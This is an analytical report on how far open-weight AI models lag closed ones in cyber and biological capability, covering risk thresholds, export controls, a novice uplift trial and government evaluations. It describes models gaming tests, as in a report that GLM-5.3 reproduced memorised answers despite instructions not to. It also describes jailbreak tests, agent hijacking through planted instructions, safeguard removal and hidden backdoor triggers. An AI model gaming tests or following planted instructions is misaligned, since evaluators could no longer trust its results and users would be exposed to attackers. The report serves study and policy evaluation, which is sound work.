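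The case for a lag under six months is good but not conclusive. The comparison with Mythos Preview came from a competitor of Zhipu. The committees also cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model to date, but that does not show that it equals Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber as a whole, which would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The comparison and Epoch AI's finding could both be right if GLM-5.3 is best at building exploits. The six-month assumption was doubtful even before the committees rejected it, because AISI had measured a four-month lag on its short tasks in July.

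Open models' progress over the summer is more worrying than the exact number of months they lag. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on the exploit test and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. Later that month, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but did not achieve the most serious result on any flaw. If the American developer was right, an open model had closed most or all of that gap by September, and any officials who expected a long wait after seeing the July scores would have been wrong.

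### What shortens the lag

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can then reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without first working out how to create them.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this without permission. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted such efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

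Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, or internal design, and denied that distillation was responsible. This does not directly contradict the allegations, because people could have collected answers from American models even if most of K3's improvement came from elsewhere. American companies can see suspicious activity on their own services, but they cannot easily tell how much copied answers improved someone else's model. Moonshot knows how it trained K3 but has a reason to play down copying.

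The limits of distillation might help explain why open models lag more in some skills than in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested these limits as a possible reason for K3's weakness at building exploits. This is plausible if closed models refuse to build exploits for ordinary customers, because a developer copying their answers would then have few examples to train on.

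Zhipu's progress suggests that a developer can also shorten the lag considerably without repeating pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 less than nine weeks after releasing GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post that quotes Zhipu's announcement, both versions use the same base model, and all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, the later stage that improves performance on specific tasks.

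Post-training material can come from distillation or from a developer's own tasks and feedback, so the announcement does not show that Zhipu copied anyone. Zhipu would also have had little opportunity to copy Mythos Preview directly, since Anthropic had not put it on general sale. If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, Zhipu probably achieved this largely by other means, and stopping distillation would restore only part of the delay between closed and open models reaching a capability.

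### What may lengthen it

The US government has also tried to slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to computing power. The latest step was the November 2026 BIS rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Without such a rule, a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in another country.

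The rule took effect on November 19, according to VOA, and also applies to customers from other restricted places. In guidance on December 1, BIS told some overseas operators already providing such services that they must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS will decide case by case, so the effect depends heavily on how many requests it approves.

Zhipu was expected to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Reuters reported on November 26 that the model was behind schedule, and one unnamed source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it probably does not explain the whole delay. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

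Longer gaps between open releases would increase the average warning but not necessarily the shortest. Suppose a developer releases an open model every six months, and each one matches closed models that are four months old. If a closed model gains a capability exactly four months before the next open release, the wait is four months. If it does so just after that, the developer matches it only in the following release, after almost ten months. The average wait is about seven months. With yearly releases, the average rises to ten months and the longest wait to almost sixteen, but the shortest is still four. Other developers may also publish open models in the meantime, which would shorten the wait.

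Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told VOA that restricting remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Measures against distillation affect post-training, so they would work sooner on the smaller releases between flagships. A model like GLM-5.3, which adds a new round of post-training to an existing base model, could therefore appear quickly despite the rule on remote computing.

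Some companies are also more exposed than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers use a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Triolo expects 2027 to be critical in showing whether domestic systems can handle long training runs nearly as well as those of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions.

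## Risk indicators and thresholds

Officials can use the time open models take to catch up with closed ones only if they know which capability they are watching for and how much of it would worry them. NTIA wanted the government to decide this in advance by keeping a portfolio of risk cases. Each case describes one specific way open models could cause harm and includes one or more indicators that officials can measure over time, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of policy responses that might reduce the risk. When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government should consider using one or more of those responses, but it may still decide to do nothing.

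NTIA wanted the portfolio to include both likely and unlikely risks, with subject-matter experts overseeing each one. Some agencies already monitor AI risks in their own fields by their own methods, and NTIA advised others to defer to them. It also told officials to consider the benefits of open models and the difficulty of enforcing any restriction when setting a threshold, so two officials who agree on how dangerous a model is could still set different thresholds.

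### Technical and social indicators

Technical indicators describe the model. NTIA's examples include whether a model can handle images as well as text, how often it makes things up, and whether an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) can change things in the outside world. Social indicators describe the world around the model, such as how many people use it, or how easily someone can buy a material that would be dangerous when combined with AI advice.

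The government needs social indicators as well as indicators about the models themselves, because a risk can grow without any new model. If suppliers stop checking who buys a certain chemical, a model that anyone could already download immediately becomes more dangerous. The government cannot take back a model's weights after release, but it can still influence social indicators, for example by regulating the chemical.

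### Why measures of size age

The simplest technical indicators measure size by the number of parameters or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer knows both figures roughly before training starts, whereas measuring ability takes a finished model, a good test and people who know how to run it. NTIA accepted size as a first step in picking out models that deserve a closer look.

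Size thresholds go out of date because developers keep getting more ability out of models of the same size. Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on some tests with about a ninth as many parameters, but it was too small to count under Biden's 2023 order. It did not exist when Biden signed the order, so the definition was out of date within nine months. NTIA expected improvements in algorithms, model designs and processors to make any numerical measure of size outdated too. It thought personal computers might one day train models as capable as the most advanced ones of 2024.

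Lowering the parameter threshold from time to time would help only a little. A limit of eight billion parameters would have covered Llama 3 8B, but also many older models of the same size that were much less capable.

NTIA therefore listed ten factors for deciding which models to monitor:

- Four concern how the developer built the model: its parameters, its training computation, its training data, and its architecture and training methods.
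- Another four concern what the model can do: the variety of tasks it can perform, its results on particular tasks, any abilities it was not trained for, and the types of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data.
- The remaining two are the specific harmful uses that people have identified, and how many people, organisations and systems use the model or feel its effects.

NTIA gave no formula for combining the factors and said their importance would vary with the situation. For a small biological design tool, the genetic data probably matters far more than the parameter count. For an image generator that people use to make abusive pictures, the number of users may matter most.

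### NTIA's worked example

In an appendix, NTIA filled in one risk case as a template. The risk is that AI models let more people make a weapon, and in smaller teams, making an attack by someone inside the United States more likely. NTIA treated expert scientists designing more potent weapons as a separate case.

The template has two indicators. One is the expertise someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult. The other is where that person can obtain the materials, which range from those that only licensed buyers can get from licensed sellers to those that anyone can find in a local shop or through an internet search.

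To fill in the values, experts would start by red-teaming the leading open and closed models (trying to get dangerous help from them). They would also check whether a model suggests materials that are easier to buy than the usual ones. A model can therefore change both indicators.

Each combination of values leads to a cell in a grid, and each cell lists the responses an agency might consider:

- **0:** do nothing
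- **1:** keep certain types of model from the public, by stopping the release of open weights and limiting who can use closed models
- **2:** make certain materials harder to get
- **3:** add security checks when customers further train closed models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data

| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
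|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NTIA's own example is in the second row. If someone with a specialised master's degree can make the weapon using a language model and materials from a supplier with no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting certain models or certain materials. If the same person needs heavily regulated materials, the grid shows 0 and the government does nothing.

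In the bottom left cell, an average person could make the weapon but would need heavily regulated materials. The only response is to restrict models, presumably because the controls on materials are already about as tight as they can be. In the top right cell, only someone with a doctorate could make the weapon, but the materials are sold in shops. The options are to restrict the materials or the further training of closed models, while open weights stay available.

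Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells, even though NTIA had just advised against restrictions. NTIA presented the grid to illustrate how officials might reach a decision, and did not propose these particular thresholds or responses.

The grid also leaves out marginal risk, the basis of NTIA's own advice. Suppose a hobbyist can already make a weapon using library books. A new model that only repeats those books would still fall in the hobbyist column, where restricting it is an option, although it adds nothing. NTIA did tell experts to consider the *additional* help a model provides. A simple fix would be to fill in the grid twice, once for people with the new model and once for people without it, and to worry about the model only if the cell changes.

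AI companies build the comparison into their own thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the agreed danger as a model that significantly helps non-experts create biological threats, compared with other resources. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* likewise defines weapons thresholds by uplift, or how much a model helps someone carry out a threat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies still differ in how they divide risks into levels, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. One company may therefore count a model's help as significant when another would not.

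### A trial with novices

Uplift is hard to measure because it requires comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve, but not how to do it or which of the available materials to use.

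The five tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial's main measure was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus in the trial carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

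Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant.

There were some signs that the models helped a little, as the group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded against 55.3 per cent of those without, and finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models completed the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with language models would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect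 or may have more than doubled the success rate.

The models were weakest at helping people assemble DNA. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial gives fairly good evidence against the most alarming possibility, that models available in mid-2025 could quickly turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. Participants had free equipment and materials, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Even so, 73 of the 77 people with models failed to complete the core tasks.

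The trial's result is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to succeed. So few people in either group did that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not prove that language models give novices no help.

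The trial also cannot show how much today's models help. The newest models it included were OpenAI's GPT-5, which participants received about two weeks before the end, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which they received four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because later tools might be better at biology or easier for beginners to use.

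The trial tested only closed models, but the result has some bearing on open ones. An open model overtook GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026. If biological ability kept pace with general ability, the trial is a rough guide to open models from around that time. That assumption is very uncertain, and open models have improved since.

### Turning a trial into a threshold

The trial measured only NTIA's first indicator, expertise. The organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. A poor result therefore suggests that a novice would be even less likely to succeed in a real attack, while a good result would not show that a novice could carry one out.

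NTIA's template asked what level of expertise someone needs to make a weapon with a model, but not how often the person has to succeed. In the trial, about one novice in twenty succeeded. If that rate is enough, novices could already meet the threshold with the internet alone, but if half of them have to succeed, both groups fell far short.

A usable threshold would have to specify the success rate, the time allowed, the resources and the comparison group. A hypothetical threshold might require at least 20 per cent of novices using a model to complete the core tasks within eight weeks, and to do so at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. The trial's results would have fallen well short of the first requirement, and the trial was too small to provide much evidence on the second.

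Trials are also slow. Almost eight months passed between the first laboratory session and publication, which is as long as the longest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. If officials wait for a published trial of a closed model, an open model may already be able to do the same by then.

Standard tests of a model's knowledge take far less time than laboratory trials, but Hong and colleagues concluded that good scores on them may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. It is therefore sensible to treat a high score as an early warning that triggers a trial and some preparation, and to set a second, higher threshold for stronger measures.

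### Yellow and red lines

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper by Chinese researchers, proposed a two-stage system in which a "yellow line" serves as an early warning that a model is approaching a "red line", beyond which the danger becomes extreme. Models below the yellow line would need only basic tests, and those above it would need stricter ones.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks either, though that finding is now old. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The yellow line is an early warning, and if it is set so low that most models cross it, it does not help officials decide which one to examine first.

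In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (Zhipu) adapted the system to open models in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They took the lines themselves from a general framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory had published in July, then asked how the lines should change when a developer publishes the weights. Their answer has four dimensions:

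- *Deployment environment* is where and how people use the model, including what oversight they are under.
- *Threat source* is who or what could cause the harm, from a malicious user to a simple mistake.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. Resilience is like the materials indicator in NTIA's template, because a change in either can change the risk even if the model stays the same. For example, if companies that sell synthetic DNA begin checking every order, society can tolerate a somewhat more capable model.

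Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that the risk threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, for three reasons. An open model has no operator who can reduce the risk by blocking requests or closing accounts. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone at once, including professional teams that can strip the safeguards and pass the modified model on to ordinary users. Finally, an attacker may get more out of a model by training it further, so its behaviour on the day of release understates what it can do.

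Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 60 on a test of dangerous ability, with closed models in mind. An open model scores 45 as released, but a well-resourced team could train it further until it scores 60. The model should then count as over the limit, despite its released score. But assessors could easily count the same danger twice by testing the further-trained version and also lowering the limit to 45. The lack of an operator and the wider range of users are separate reasons that might still justify a lower limit for open models.

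In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI also allow for thresholds to rise over time, because open weights help defenders too. Whether thresholds should rise depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers' tools.

I expect resilience to be the hardest dimension to apply, because the framework does not specify whose resilience counts. Published weights are available in every country at once, and a country with good cyber defences and careful DNA suppliers can withstand more misuse than one with neither.

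The larger weakness is that Concordia AI and Z.AI do not quantify how much lower the risk threshold for an open model should be, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This approach is flexible, but outsiders cannot check whether a developer has applied the framework properly. Z.AI publishes some of the strongest open models, so it has an interest in the outcome of that judgement.

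### China's draft export catalogue

The Chinese government has proposed numerical thresholds, though for a different purpose. On October 16, 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including the weights. A model would be covered if it met any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology.

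| Test | Chinese models over the line in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Understates models that use only part of their network for each task |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 | A developer can choose a size just under the limit |
| Among the world's top ten in public evaluations | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree |

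The first two tests both measure size, but they give very different results. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build large models that activate only a small part of the network for each task. Such a model can have a huge number of parameters and still need relatively little computation to train. The largest Chinese training runs had reached only about a fifth of the computation limit, while four models had already passed the parameter limit.

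The ranking test does not go out of date, because the top ten changes as models improve. But the top ten always contains ten models, regardless of how many of them are dangerous. A model can also drop out because others overtake it, without becoming any safer. And since the draft allows rankings by measures such as efficiency or how often people use a model, the test could cover many more than ten models, including some fairly weak ones.

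Other entries in the draft are closer to what NTIA had in mind because they concern a specific dangerous ability, whatever the size of the model. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code if the technology meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that helps people find software flaws would need a licence.

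The catalogue's main purpose, however, is to keep valuable technology in China. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies as the reasons for the update, and ChinaTalk classes the rules on large models as mainly intellectual property protection. A small model that was unusually helpful to someone building a weapon could pass all three tests for large models without needing a licence, so the American government could not simply borrow these thresholds to deal with misuse.

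China's proposed AI export controls may not stop many open releases. A ministry spokesperson promised to clear open-source technology immediately once a company applies, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

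The consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and on December 3 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. One part has applied since October 16, requiring companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies, such as licensing a model's weights to a foreign company, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) ("Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one"). Registration gives the ministry information about exports, but it is not a licensing requirement.

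### Thresholds in the United States

No US federal agency appears to have published thresholds for restricting open-weight models, more than two years after NTIA recommended them. The nearest equivalents were thresholds based on training compute, which the government has withdrawn. Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that requirement ended with the order in January 2025. That same month, his administration's AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold in an export control on the weights of advanced models. BIS formally removed that control in its November 2026 rule on remote computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, still uses the 10^26 figure.

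American open-weight models are exempt from the White House's unpublished review of new models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), so any thresholds in that review would not apply to them. CAISI publishes test scores for open models, but without a threshold, officials cannot tell from a score whether they should consider acting.

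## Government tests of open models

Officials need test results to apply a threshold to open models, and the US government began publishing some in September 2025. Over the following year, CAISI released six evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, five of them after the weights were public. The most useful test for judging a release would measure what the model could do after an attacker modified it, but CAISI has published little about that.

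### What a test consists of

CAISI usually runs an open model on its own servers, because filters on the developer's service could distort tests of safeguards. It first measures what the model can do. In its capture-the-flag tasks, the model must break into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI has collected 285 difficult tasks from a platform that Arizona State University developed. Another cyber test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, contains the 41 Chrome flaws that British and American testers gave Kimi K3. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the program and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores the result on 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can score fairly well without completing an attack.

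These scores may understate what a model can do, because CAISI allowed GLM-5.2 at most 300 messages per flaw and an attacker with more time and money could let it continue. They may also be too high, because both sets of tasks are public and a model may have seen the answers in training. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory in tests by the security company Irregular, although Irregular had told it not to. A correct answer recalled from memory shows little about how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about.

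Biological danger is harder to test in public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions. It measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The science benchmarks in the same assessment cover ordinary physics, chemistry and biology. CAISI has published evidence of how willing GLM-5.2 is to discuss dangerous biology, but not of how much it would help someone make a weapon. CAISI or its partner agencies may have tested this privately, since detailed results could help people trying to make one.

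CAISI gives closed American models the same tasks for comparison. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests and also run separate filters on their servers to screen requests and answers. CAISI measures capability without the filters, because a blocked request would make a closed model look less capable than it is. It measures safeguards on the public versions, with the filters on. People who run an open model themselves have no such filters unless they add some, so CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any.

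Safeguard tests cover misuse by the model's user. CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Hijacking tests cover attacks on the user. CAISI had the model act as an office assistant with simulated email, calendars and documents, and planted hostile instructions in them. An assistant that follows those instructions might send the user's passwords to an attacker.

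For an open model, the hijacking results stay relevant longer than the jailbreak results. Anyone who wants dangerous help can remove the model's refusals, so its resistance to jailbreaks does not matter. But a company that downloads the model to handle its email does not want to make it easier to hijack, so the hijacking results still describe the company's risk.

CAISI checks a model for political bias by asking it about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, then measuring how many of the party's talking points it repeats. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a date or a phrase. It is much harder to find than political bias because a tester who does not know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary tests without setting it off.

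The 2025 action plan called for checks for backdoors, but CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 includes no such test, and CAISI's main findings on the DeepSeek and Kimi models do not mention one. Good scores on the other tests are very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Testing what an attacker could make

People who have a model's weights can change it in two ways that matter for testing. They can remove its refusals, which exposes abilities it already has, or train it further on a dangerous task, which may give it new ones. Further training takes good data, expertise and computing power, so it is mainly a concern with well-funded groups and states, though they can share the retrained model with others.

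OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers simulated an attacker with considerable skill and resources by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible at risky tasks in biology and cyber. They then compared these versions with existing open and closed models.

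The altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This design suits a decision about marginal risk because it compares the most dangerous version of the model an attacker could plausibly make with what attackers can already get. However, OpenAI was judging its own product against danger levels it had set itself, and it studied only two fields. The result also becomes less reliable over time, because later attackers will be able to train the same weights with better methods and data than OpenAI had in 2025.

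CAISI did not attempt this with GLM-5.2. It left the model's built-in refusals in place and noted that its safeguard results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The refusals probably made little difference to the exploit scores, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. In biology, where the model refused some questions, an altered copy could provide considerably more information. CAISI's results also do not show how much further training would improve GLM-5.2's performance in exploits or biology.

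*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers made a copy of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals and found that it could still perform most of its normal tasks. If removing safeguards had also damaged the model, people might have had a reason to keep some of them. The experiment was about refusals, however, and does not show how dangerous GLM-5.3 could become with further training.

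Once a developer has published the weights, a government tester could run the full worst-case study without anyone's permission. The study would be slower and more expensive than benchmarks, so it makes sense to reserve it for models that come close to a dangerous capability in ordinary tests.

### CAISI's six evaluations

The evaluations vary a good deal in scope, and only one preceded the weights.

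| Model | Published | What CAISI examined | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | Performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias, adoption | After release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | Performance, political bias, adoption | 36 days after release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | Performance and cost | After release |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Performance, hijacking, safeguards in cyber and biology | 31 days after release |
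| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 23, 2026 | Cyber | Four days before the date planned for the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | September 17, 2026 | Cyber | About three weeks after the weights |

In the broadest test, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions. R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

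CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates were lower than that ratio might suggest. On one set of questions, V3.1 repeated these narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the bias must come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

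These results are most useful to someone choosing a model, since an agent that strangers can easily hijack is a bad product. They are much less useful for deciding whether publishing the weights made the world more dangerous, because anyone who wanted help with an attack could have removed the refusals from gpt-oss as well. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had found security flaws and political bias in one company's models, which is not enough to support a claim about foreign AI in general.

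In its next, narrower evaluation, in December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored well above V3.1 on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5 per cent against 36.7), but both models scored 40 per cent on the other, Cybench. An official who saw only one of these results could have concluded either that Chinese cyber ability was rising quickly or that it had stalled.

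The political results varied with the language of the question. Kimi repeated about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier DeepSeek ones. CAISI reported no tests of safeguards or hijacking for this model.

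The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation covered only capability and cost. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, but only one, the capture-the-flag set, tested cyber skills. V4 Pro scored 32 per cent on it, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score statistically after running only some of the tasks. That evidence is good enough for a general ranking but weak for judging a particular dangerous skill. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. A low price helps attackers as well as businesses, because attackers can afford more attempts at finding software flaws.

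CAISI (2026) tested safeguards again with GLM-5.2, finishing on July 8, about three weeks after the model's release, and publishing the results nine days later. GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but helped with every exploit task. The difference was that the exploit tasks stated no malicious purpose, and they look much like the work of a legitimate security researcher. An attacker would also leave the malicious purpose out of a request.

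GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, however, they succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models. Open or Chinese models are therefore not inevitably as vulnerable to hijacking as DeepSeek was in 2025.

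Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, so the assessment by CAISI and its British counterpart came out before the weights. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and on average got six steps further into the simulated company network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was available to them, and K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built into it. K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in, but not that it could break into a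 well-defended company.

The same model can get different scores on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 17 report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment published six days later. A three-point gap between two models in separate publications may therefore not reflect a difference in ability.

NIST's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date in its assessment of September 17, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). CAISI put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry measured a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

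Anthropic published tests on September 29 that are very likely the ones the House committees later attributed to an unnamed American developer. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Human researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the software that runs devices. These findings are better evidence of skill than a benchmark score, because the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

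Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants the government to review open models, so it has an interest in this comparison. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. Irregular reported that the model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, somewhat different assessment.

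These results should not be combined into one ranking, because scores are reliably comparable only when they come from the same tester. In the July joint assessment, the most capable closed models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the 41 flaws. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 14 per cent of attempts. The models tested in July may have been stronger, or the two teams may have set up the test or counted success differently.

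### Tests in Britain and Japan

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests open models after release. CAISI's reports usually describe a particular Chinese model and compare it with American ones, whereas AISI's July 2026 study was about the cyber lag. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the study was AISI's first public assessment of that lag.

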